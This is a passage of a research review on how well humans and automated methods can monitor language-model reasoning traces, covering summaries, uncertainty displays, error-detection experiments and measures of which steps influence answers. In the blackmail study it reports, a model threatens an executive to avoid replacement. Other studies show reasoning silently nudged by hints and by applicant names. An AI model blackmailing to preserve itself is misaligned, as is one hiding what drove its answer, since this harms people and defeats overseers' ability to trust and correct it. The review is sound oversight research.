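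OpenAI's guide, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, likewise states that its programming interface doesn't return the reasoning text. Developers can see how many tokens the model used for reasoning and can ask for a summary, though the summary options have varied between models. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply to JD42 quotes the company's guide as offering concise summaries for one model and detailed ones for another.

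By contrast, anyone who runs an openly released model can read everything it writes. Researchers have collected full traces from DeepSeek R1, for example.

Davies and Bearman (2026) say in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers withhold traces because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw traces with the evaluator METR, for a risk assessment in 2026. Under this proposal, an ordinary overseer would still have only the summary and could not check it against the original trace.

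### What a readable version costs

The reasoning traces most useful for training models may be unpleasant for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They trained a separate version of each model on each of four kinds of reasoning: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the answer, and short, correct derivations generated by an algorithm. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations.

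Training on the raw traces gave the most accurate answers in three of the four models. The researchers then showed each kind of reasoning to a separate group of 25 people, 100 in total, and each person rated five examples. The table gives some of the typical ratings for clarity, out of 5, and for mental demand, where lower is better.

| | Raw traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Correct derivations |
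|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People rated the raw traces lowest on every measure of interpretability and found them the most demanding. The gap between summaries and raw traces is large, but the researchers tested statistical significance only for the difference between raw traces and correct derivations, so the evidence that summaries are easier to read is weaker.

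These ratings measure legibility. Bhambri and colleagues label the last two clarity questions "faithfulness", but readers can't tell from a text whether it reflects what determined the model's answer. A summary that drops a confused passage may seem to have fewer gaps than the trace it came from. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone could find an error.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and should generate separate explanations for users. Those explanations would be easier to read, but they could differ from the reasoning they replace. In the later experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, people who saw a one-sided argument written after the answer accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

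Summaries stay closer to the original, but the summarizer still has to decide what matters. Anthropic's guide includes a summary of the reasoning for a simple problem, finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary keeps all three divisions, so a reader can check each one. A trace of several thousand words would need much heavier cutting. If the model had dismissed a second interpretation of the question for a bad reason, a summarizer might cut that passage as a dead end and remove the only sign that the final answer rested on a mistake. Summarizers might keep planning sentences more often, but causal tests are needed to show whether those sentences have much influence on the answer.

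Another approach is to train the model to reason more briefly, so that people can read the original reasoning instead of a summary. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared several ways of doing this. Shorter traces were usually less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions, although some methods cut the length by 40% to 65% without this loss. The traces mostly remained as useful for detecting when something had biased the answer. Where they became less useful for this, the decline was larger when training had shortened them more.

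An overseer with access to the trace can also have a readable version next to it. Davies and Bearman describe how an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed hard-to-read passages of reasoning with a "plain-language interpretation" of each. The reader could start with the interpretation and check any doubtful phrase against the original. This is harder with a summary of the whole trace, because a reader can't look up a passage the summary never mentions.

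## What happens when units are compared in the same experiment?

The studies of marks, steps, maps and plans each used different problems, errors and readers, so if maps score higher in one study than steps do in another, the difference may not be due to the maps. Two experiments from 2026 compared several units using the same problems and similar readers. One varied which part of an answer an uncertainty score applied to, and the other varied how the model presented its reasoning.

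### Uncertainty about words, relations and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight yes-or-no questions about medicine, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. The participants lived in the United States, had used language models before and didn't work in medicine. Four of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer was that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Participants could open the sources listed under each answer or search the web before they decided.

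The content of the answers was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 48:

- One group saw no information about uncertainty.
- One saw words shaded in red, with a darker shade where the model had given a word a lower probability. A slider set how uncertain a word had to be before the interface shaded it.
- One saw a diagram of relations, in which lines joined a central claim to arguments for and against it. Each box had an uncertainty percentage. The model stated these percentages itself, and the researchers adjusted them with the method that Freedman and colleagues had developed for argumentative language models.
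- One saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had also stated itself.

The table gives the estimates from the study's confirmatory analysis. Some other figures in the paper differ from these.

| | No uncertainty | Words | Relations | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
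| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Word marks made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount whether it was right (5.9 points) or wrong (5.6 points), so they didn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. Most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so most of the text stays unshaded, and readers may have taken the lack of shading as a sign that the answer was correct. Some of the programmers who worked with highlighted code made a similar assumption.

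The rise in agreement barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers compared three kinds of display with plain text on ten outcomes. Even if the displays had no effect, one or two of those 30 comparisons would be expected to reach it by chance.

People given the relation diagram checked answers less often than people given no uncertainty information. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The sizes of these drops are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives much lower figures for link clicks in the relation group. But the drops are consistent with participants' own accounts, in which people with the diagram were more likely to report that they had relied on the model's answer (74.3% against 67.5%).

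Readers who skip the sources could miss an error. The answer about spironolactone listed a source called "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means that the regulator hasn't approved the drug for that purpose, so the title alone contradicts the answer.

Even so, people with the diagram were about as accurate as everyone else. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let them judge the answer without outside help. In support of this, people with the diagram searched the web more than twice as often when the model was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), so they had some sense of which answers to check. But they still agreed with more than half of the wrong answers. Checking may also have helped little on such hard questions, in which case doing less of it would barely affect accuracy. One participant reported carefully verifying everything through web searches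 but got only half the questions right.

The uncertainty scores for whole answers could have helped readers in this experiment, but readers made little use of them. The four wrong answers had scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who rejected every answer with a score above 50% would have judged five of these seven correctly. Yet people who saw the scores agreed with wrong answers no less often than people who didn't. Several complained that they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. Seven answers are too few to show how reliable such scores are in general.

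These results can't show whether the size of the unit made the difference, because each unit came with its own way of measuring uncertainty and its own display. A diagram without percentages might have reduced web searches just as much. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each unit calls for a different method, and that forcing one method on all of them would produce displays nobody would use. The experiment is therefore useful to a designer choosing between the three displays as they stand, but less useful for deciding how finely to divide an answer.

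### Six ways of setting out the reasoning

Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning itself by having GPT-5 solve each problem under six different instructions. They kept only problems that it got right all six times. The final set had 27 problems: nine in school arithmetic, nine in logic and symbol manipulation, and nine factual questions that required combining several pieces of text. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces.

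The 50 participants were recruited through announcements in university classes. Each checked six traces of one problem for errors, one in each format, shown in random order. Only some of the traces contained errors. For each trace, participants chose the faulty step, "no error" or "I cannot determine". The interface divided every format into steps, including the direct answer.

The six formats were:

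- a plain chain of thought
- a plan followed by the solution, known as plan-and-solve
- a series of subproblems solved in order
- a direct answer
- several chains of thought with a majority vote
- a solution that followed a reusable template

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Faulty step located | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
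| Plan and solution | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Chains with a vote | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Template | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

People flagged more than 90% of the flawed traces in every format. The formats differed more in whether people found the right step and whether they flagged sound traces. With a plan, people nearly always noticed an error but often blamed the wrong step. This may be because a false premise in a plan can reappear when the model carries the plan out, so the reader could blame either step when only one counts as correct.

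The localization column leaves out people who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. If they count as failures, the rates fall to 87.5% for plain chains, 73.1% for subproblems and 50.0% for plans. Plain chains still come first, and their lead over subproblems grows from 5 points to 14.

### How much weight can the percentages bear?

Each percentage is based on a small number of judgments. The false-alarm rates for plain chains and plans, 7.7% and 19.2%, differ by three answers out of 26. An exact test that treats the judgments as independent gives a p-value of 0.42, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between plain chains and plans in locating errors is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

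The number of traces is even smaller. Lim and colleagues planted errors in three problems of each type, but on the factual questions they planted them only in subproblems and templates, where they could change a fact cleanly. The results for flawed plain chains and for flawed plans therefore each come from only six traces. If two or three of the errors in plans were unusually hard to locate, they could account for much of the gap.

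This uneven placement also affects the false-alarm rates. Everyone who got a factual question saw a sound plain chain. If a third of the participants were in that group, they supplied about 17 of the 26 judgments of sound plain chains, but a smaller share of the 24 judgments of sound subproblems. Plain chains may therefore have a lower false-alarm rate because their material was easier. The comparison between plain chains and plans doesn't have this flaw, because errors appeared in both for the same types of problem.

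Seeing one problem six times may have made errors easier to notice in every format. A reader who has just seen Janet earn 18 dollars in one version will be suspicious when she earns 82 in the next. An overseer usually has only one version of the reasoning, so detection rates above 90% are probably too high to expect in ordinary use.

The preference for plans is also slight, since plans received only two more of the 50 votes than either plain chains or subproblems. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, participants chose subproblems most often, with 13 votes to 10 for plain chains, although people had located errors more often in plain chains.

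### What a flag is worth when most traces are sound

About half of the traces that Lim and colleagues showed for most formats were flawed. If a model is usually right, an overseer will see far more sound traces than flawed ones, and even a modest false-alarm rate will produce many unnecessary warnings. If *p* is the share of traces that are flawed, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then:

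share of flags that are right = *pD* / [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 traces, of which 50 are flawed, and performs as the participants did.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged, out of 50 | Sound traces flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 46 | 73 | 39% |
| Plan and solution | 48 | 183 | 21% |
| Subproblems | 46 | 198 | 19% |

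Reviewers miss the same number of errors with plain chains as with subproblems, but they raise 125 more false alarms with subproblems. If half the traces were flawed, 92% of flags would be correct with plain chains and 82% with subproblems, so an experiment with that balance makes the difference look much less important.

These shares are rough because they rest on so few judgments. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 2% to 24% for plain chains and 9% to 40% for subproblems. With those limits in the formula, the share of flags that are right ranges from 17% to 69% for plain chains and from 11% to 34% for subproblems. These ranges overlap, so the calculation shows why false alarms matter but doesn't establish that plain chains produce fewer of them.

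The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, but research on visual search suggests that they don't. Targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, because they become less willing to report a target.

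If readers of reasoning respond the same way, their flags could become more reliable while more errors get through. Suppose the detection rate for plain chains fell from 92% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 7.7% to 3%. Then 55% of flags would be right, up from 39%, but the overseer would miss 15 of the 50 flawed traces, up from four. The size of any such change is unknown, because looking for an object in a picture is a different task from following an argument.

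In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed. They fixed only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one good result may be enough to make people less watchful.

### Why plain text came first in one experiment and last in another

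Lim and colleagues got their best results with a plain chain of thought, whereas plain text did worst in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with interactive displays. These findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things.

Zhou and colleagues used the same reasoning in all four displays. A language model first tagged the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in each solution, and a second stage turned the tagged version into the four displays, so any mistake appeared in all of them. The experiment therefore compared layouts, although the interactive displays also had extra features.

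Lim and colleagues used the same interface for every format but let the content vary. GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format, so readers of the plan format had to check a plan as well as the steps that carried it out. Readers of the subproblem format also had to judge whether the model had divided the problem sensibly. This extra text could contain errors or seem wrong when it was correct, which would explain the higher false-alarm rates. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the formats also differed in length, wording and level of detail.

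"Plain" also means different things in the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues presented plain text as ordinary paragraphs, but Lim and colleagues presented their plain chains as separate steps. In that respect, those chains were closer to the display that showed one step at a time, which beat paragraphs.

Together, the results suggest keeping the reasoning simple and laying it out clearly, as Zhou and colleagues' graph did. Neither experiment put a plan or a set of subproblems into an interactive display, which might make the extra text easier to manage. A better layout does not always help, because Wang and colleagues also derived their text and graphs from the same reasoning, and the graph made decisions worse on visual problems.

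People located 95.5% of errors in one kind of plain text and 66.1% in the other. These scores are not directly comparable because participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues faced nine types of error instead of two, in somewhat longer solutions, and never saw the same problem in several formats.

### Separating unit, layout, length and wording

An experiment could separate these influences by starting with one set of traces and changing a single feature at a time. *LongEval* (2023), a partial precedent, had people judge whether summaries were faithful to their source documents. Some gave a verdict on a whole summary, while others judged it piece by piece, usually clause by clause, and these verdicts were averaged. Only the unit of judgment differed, and people agreed with each other more when they judged the smaller pieces. But people can agree on a wrong verdict, so an experiment on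 reasoning would also need errors with known locations.

Janet's problem shows how such an experiment could vary each feature:

| Feature | One version | Other version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reader gives a verdict on each line | Reader gives one verdict on the whole solution | Everything on the screen except the question |
| Layout | Numbered list | Boxes joined by arrows | The sentences |
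| Length | "16 × 3 = 48." | "16 × 3 = 48. The result of this multiplication is 48." | The claims |
| Wording | "16 × 3 = 48." | "16 times three is 48." | The claims and, roughly, the length |

The longer version only repeats what the shorter one contains. If it also explained that Janet eats three of the 16 eggs, readers might catch the mistake because that detail gave them a reason to check, and the experimenters would attribute an effect of content to length. Length needs its own comparison because extra text can change people's judgments whether or not that text is right. For instance, the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

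Combining two versions of each of four features gives 16 versions of every trace. Each reader would see a problem only once, in one version, so readers could not compare formats as they could in the study by Lim and colleagues. Each version of a feature would receive half of all the judgments, so the same judgments could be used to measure the effects of all four features. The design would also show whether features interact, for example whether a graph helps only when the text is long.

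A plan adds claims of its own, so it can't be made by rearranging existing text. To test its effect, researchers could add a plan to some traces and an equally long restatement of the problem to others, and put the same error in the steps of both. If people did worse with the plan, the extra length alone could not explain it.

After giving a verdict, every reader would click on the sentence where the reasoning first went wrong. Scoring that click the same way for all versions would keep unit size from affecting the score. Readers should also report whether they could have solved the problem themselves. Palod and colleagues found that people who already knew the answer judged the model best when they saw only its solution, while those who thought they might work it out given time did better with an explanation.

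The same approach would work for uncertainty marks. Researchers could score each word's uncertainty, average those scores over each step and over the whole answer, and show all three in the same shade of red. Villavicencio and colleagues would expect this to put some units at a disadvantage, but it would show whether people respond to the size of the marked piece, which their own comparison could not show.

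Such an experiment would need many more judgments than the existing ones. It would need about 107 independent judgments of sound traces in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8%. That is roughly four times as many as Lim and colleagues had. Detecting a difference between 8% and 12%, which would still matter to someone reading thousands of traces, would take about 880 per condition. Several judgments from one person are not fully independent, so the number needed in practice would be higher.

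The experiment should also vary how common errors are, with half of the traces flawed for some readers and 5% for others. At 5%, a reader who judges 40 traces sees two flawed ones, so 200 readers would provide 400 judgments of flawed traces, or 25 for each of the 16 versions.

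## Do the steps people read match what drives the model?

People who check a model's reasoning usually ask whether each step is correct. They can also ask whether the step influenced the answer, and a step can pass one test and fail the other. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16 cm, then adds the correct figure, 13, to the other two sides without mentioning the change. A reader would be right to flag the 16, but the answer didn't depend on it.

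| | Influenced the answer | Did not influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | A sound plan that the model then carries out | True arithmetic written after the answer is settled |
| Wrong step | "16 × 3 = 48" in Janet's problem, if the model used the 48 to reach 82 dollars | A side of 16 cm that the model later treats as 13 |

As Fok and Weld argue, someone checking a single answer has little need to know whether the stated reasons influenced it. But a manager auditing a model that screens job applicants needs to know whether the reasons are good and whether they determined the outcome.

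Barez and colleagues suggest testing a statement's influence by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. This test is hard to apply to a long trace because the model may correct the altered statement a few lines later. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure influence using only text that the model itself would write.

### Measuring a sentence's influence

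In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that the sentence is a good unit for explaining a model's reasoning. Sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match the steps a language model picks out when asked to divide a reasoning trace. Paragraphs are more likely to mix several steps.

Their main measure, counterfactual importance, compares the answers a model reaches with and without a given sentence:

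1. Keep the trace up to the point just before the sentence, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
3. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Researchers call each continuation a rollout. To compare meanings, a program converts sentences into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs in the data. The formula for the last step is:

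importance = the sum, over all answers *a*, of p′(*a*) × ln[p′(*a*) / p(*a*)]

Here p(*a*) is the share of rollouts that end in answer *a* when the model writes the original sentence, and p′(*a*) is the share when it writes a different one. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the shares are the same in both cases, and it grows as they differ more.

In one problem from the study, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, using four binary digits for each of the five digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose half of the rollouts normally end in 19 and half in 20, but 90% end in 19 once the model has written a sentence about the leading digit. The importance of that sentence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

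Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. These 20 traces averaged 144.2 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types, such as recalling a fact, calculating and checking earlier work.

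Sentences that plan, express doubt or return to an earlier point had the highest counterfactual importance, while calculations and recalled facts had less. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. In the binary problem, the multiplication "5 × 4 = 20" only carried out the model's earlier plan to count four binary digits for every digit. It looks decisive under the older method because a model interrupted just after it would probably answer 20.

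The researchers also found that some components inside the model concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, again mostly ones that plan, express doubt or check. When the researchers blocked attention to one sentence at a time, the effects on later sentences were only weakly related to those found by resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). The methods' results therefore agree more on which types of sentence tend to matter than on how much one particular sentence affects another.

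The result comes from ten problems of one kind, chosen because the model's answers to them varied. It also concerns plans that a model writes in the middle of its reasoning. Approving a plan in advance is different, because coding agents often abandon steps they have planned. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an average trace would need about 14,400 continuations at 100 rollouts per sentence.

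### The change in the chance of an answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure from reinforcement learning called advantage:

advantage = chance of reaching the answer after the step − chance of reaching it before the step

The answer can be the correct one or the one the model gave in the original trace. Du and colleagues mostly use the model's answer because they want to explain what the model did.

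Their main example is a long trace on a competition geometry problem. At one point the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and checked again. Some 85 steps later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The later remark uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point and raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The earlier remark looks equally important, but it didn't change that chance, so its advantage was zero.

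Unlike counterfactual importance, advantage has a direction and concerns a single answer. The table compares the two measures for the binary problem, with 19 as the answer of interest and assuming the model otherwise answers 19 and 20 half the time each.

| What happens once the sentence is written | Importance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 rises to 90% | 0.51 | +0.40 |
| 19 falls to 10% | 0.51 | −0.40 |
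| 19 stays at 50%, but half of the other answers change from 20 to 18 | 0.35 | 0 |

The measures also treat predictable steps differently. Suppose a model solving Janet's problem subtracts the three eaten eggs in 95% of rollouts, and gets 18 dollars every time it does and never otherwise. The chance of 18 dollars is 95% before the subtraction and 100% after it, so the advantage is only 0.05. Counterfactual importance ignores rollouts that still contain the subtraction and compares the 100% chance with the step to the 0% chance without it, so it gives the step great weight. But only about five of every 100 rollouts remain, and Du and colleagues point out that so few rollouts make the measure unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing.

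Advantage shows where the answer became more or less likely, but an overseer shouldn't use it to decide which steps to check for errors. If a model multiplied 16 by 3 every time it tried Janet's problem, that wrong step would have an advantage of zero, compared with about 0.5 if the model did so only half the time.

Random variation is a problem for both measures. Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts per step. If the true chance stays at 50%, two neighbouring estimates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 5% of the time, which would produce about 15 false discoveries in a trace of 300 steps. The researchers therefore looked for lasting shifts in the estimates and called a step consequential only if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the chance by more than 10 points.

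### How few steps are consequential

Such steps made up about 2% of the total in traces from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its extended thinking mode turned off, and even less with it turned on. Responses to school arithmetic and easier competition problems often contained none, while those to the hardest competition problems almost always had at least one.

The types of step that mattered partly match Bogdan and colleagues' findings. In correct responses, steps that expressed doubt were among the most often consequential, whether thinking was on or off. With thinking on, calculations were too. In incorrect responses, the step that stated the final answer was the most often consequential. With thinking off, the model often seemed to produce a wrong answer at the very end instead of working towards it in earlier steps.

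With thinking on, the probability of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of incorrect responses, and a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24%. There may therefore be no single step that sent the model wrong for an overseer to find.

With thinking, the share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to be right from the first step onwards also rose, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every rollout includes the rest of the reasoning, so the figure could also mean that the model reliably works out the answer as it reasons. Distinguishing these explanations requires stopping the reasoning early or examining the model's internal state.

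A cue in the question can make the written steps matter less to the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. When they added a cue suggesting the opposite, the share of answers that agreed with the cue rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. Even a sentence that mentioned the cue could have no effect on the answer, because the cue had already fixed it.

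### Can people see which steps depend on which?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influence later ones. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 GSM8K problems. For each target sentence, they deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the target again. An earlier sentence counted as influential if deleting it changed the target's meaning.

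Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a problem, the trace up to the target sentence, and four marked candidates, only one of which was influential. It also showed how the target would begin if the influential one were missing. Participants took a median of 44 seconds per question and could earn a bonus for doing well.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scientific training, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference.

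The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of the time on those from Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Readers may have had some insight into DeepSeek-R1's traces and been misled by Qwen3-32B's. That explanation fits the results as well as the universal failure Levy and colleagues describe.

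When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right on 10 of 25 questions, or 40%. The paper's body gives this figure, but its abstract gives 42%, which must be an error because it would mean ten and a half right answers. The group's most popular answer was also right on 40% of all 50 questions. Guessing would do at least that well only about 1.4% of the time, so the group did better than chance, although its most popular answer was still wrong on most questions.

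### Is deleting one sentence a fair test?

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters". One option gives the distance, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that sentence is removed, the model starts to say what it should find first. In another question, the model calculates that 16 glasses cost 64 dollars and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The correct answer is "Okay, let's see", the first sentence of the trace, but most participants chose a calculation.

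These examples show that a model's wording can depend on remarks that a reader would skip, but not that the remarks affected the answer. Both models solved all of these problems, and the test recorded only changes in the next sentence.

Deleting a sentence can also fail to reveal that the model depends on its information, if that information appears elsewhere. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence multiplies 20 by four, and most participants said that it depended on an early sentence giving the fourfold relation. The test counted this answer as wrong because deleting that sentence didn't change the target. But a later sentence and the problem itself also state the relation, so the model may still have depended on it.

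Levy and colleagues had the models always write the most probable next token, which rules out random variation between runs but creates another difficulty. The test can count a tiny influence and miss a large one, because a deletion that lowers a token's probability from 51% to 49% can change the whole sentence, while one that lowers it from 99% to 55% may change nothing.

Removing a sentence may also leave a trace that the model would never write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of such artificial changes in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario in which a model working as an office assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other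 traces usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model generated when it repeatedly continued the trace from the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

Models also restate ideas that researchers have removed, so Macar and colleagues resampled until an idea stopped reappearing. They called the number of attempts the idea's resilience, and measured importance using only the rollouts in which the idea never came back.

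With ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence in the blackmail traces had similar effects. With the stricter measure, planning sentences, such as those proposing to tell the executive that the affair would come to light, had noticeably larger effects than other types. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them and had almost no effect on the decision, even though an overseer would naturally read a statement like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" as the motive for the blackmail.

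Macar and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, because the model's internal state could still favour self-preservation without the text expressing it. Their method also takes too much computation to use on every trace. But it tests something closer to what an overseer wants to know, which is whether the decision would change if the idea were absent. Levy and colleagues' experiment shows that people can't predict the effects of deleting a sentence. It would take a separate experiment to test whether people could pick out the steps that changed an answer, as measured by resampling.

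### Influence that no single step reveals

Sometimes an unmentioned fact slightly affects many steps. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they found a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer parts of the trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue.

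The hinted answer became more likely as Macar and colleagues copied more sentences, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced which facts the model recalled and how often it reconsidered. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They call this nudged reasoning. The trace helps produce the answer, but the hint has biased the trace throughout.

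The researchers found something similar when they had a model screen applicants for a technology job and changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black woman or a white man. On average, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the effect was statistically clear for only five of the eight résumés. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified were among those that most often led to rejection. A reader could check such a sentence against the résumé and find it reasonable, and would have to compare many traces for applicants with different names to see the bias.

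### Can a program tell which steps mattered?

If a step's importance were visible in its wording, a language model might detect it even when people can't. Du and colleagues had four models of different sizes rate the steps in traces from Qwen3-1.7B. They also trained versions of the same models for this task, with measured advantages as examples.

The researchers scored each model by how well it ranked consequential steps above the others. The measure, PR-AUC, is the average share of selected steps that are consequential as the reader works down the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the researchers had to estimate the advantages. They put the realistic maximum at roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

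| | Trained models | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in incorrect responses | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Steps in correct responses | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Without training, the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum on problems from the same collections. Training helped most with incorrect responses, but Du and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer. In correct responses, where the model must identify the step at which the solution was found, even trained models had little success.

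A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may reveal more. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models on two sets of mathematics problems. They counted a step as important if the model couldn't reach the correct answer without it. They removed steps from each trace one by one, starting with those that seemed least important, and restored a step if the model no longer answered correctly or the shortened trace was no longer something it might plausibly write.

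Removing steps according to a ranking based on signals from inside the model left 18% to 31% of them. Using a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model that read the text of the steps, left 31% to 43%. Removing steps in random order left fewer than Gemini's ranking did in all ten comparisons, so Gemini's ranking was worse than a random one, at least for finding a short trace that still works.

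The researchers then trained a small program called a probe to recognise important steps from the model's activations. It was right at least 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of important and removable steps, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini reached 60% at most. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled steps while Gemini was given none, and because the labels came from the method based on internal signals. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to check whether the result was circular. Programs trained only on the text also did worse than the probe, so training alone doesn't explain its lead.

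However, the probe worked about as well on the activations of a different model that read the trace. That model had only the problem and the text to work from, so the text must carry much of the information about each step's importance, in a form that a reader doesn't easily recognise.

When important steps are rare, most of the steps a probe flags will be unimportant, just as most of a reader's flags are wrong when nearly all traces are sound. Suppose 20 steps out of 1,000 are important, which is about the share that Du and colleagues found consequential. A probe that correctly classifies about 80% of important steps and 80% of the others would flag 16 important steps and 196 unimportant ones. Important steps were much more common under Nikankin and colleagues' definition, so the two studies' results don't conflict.

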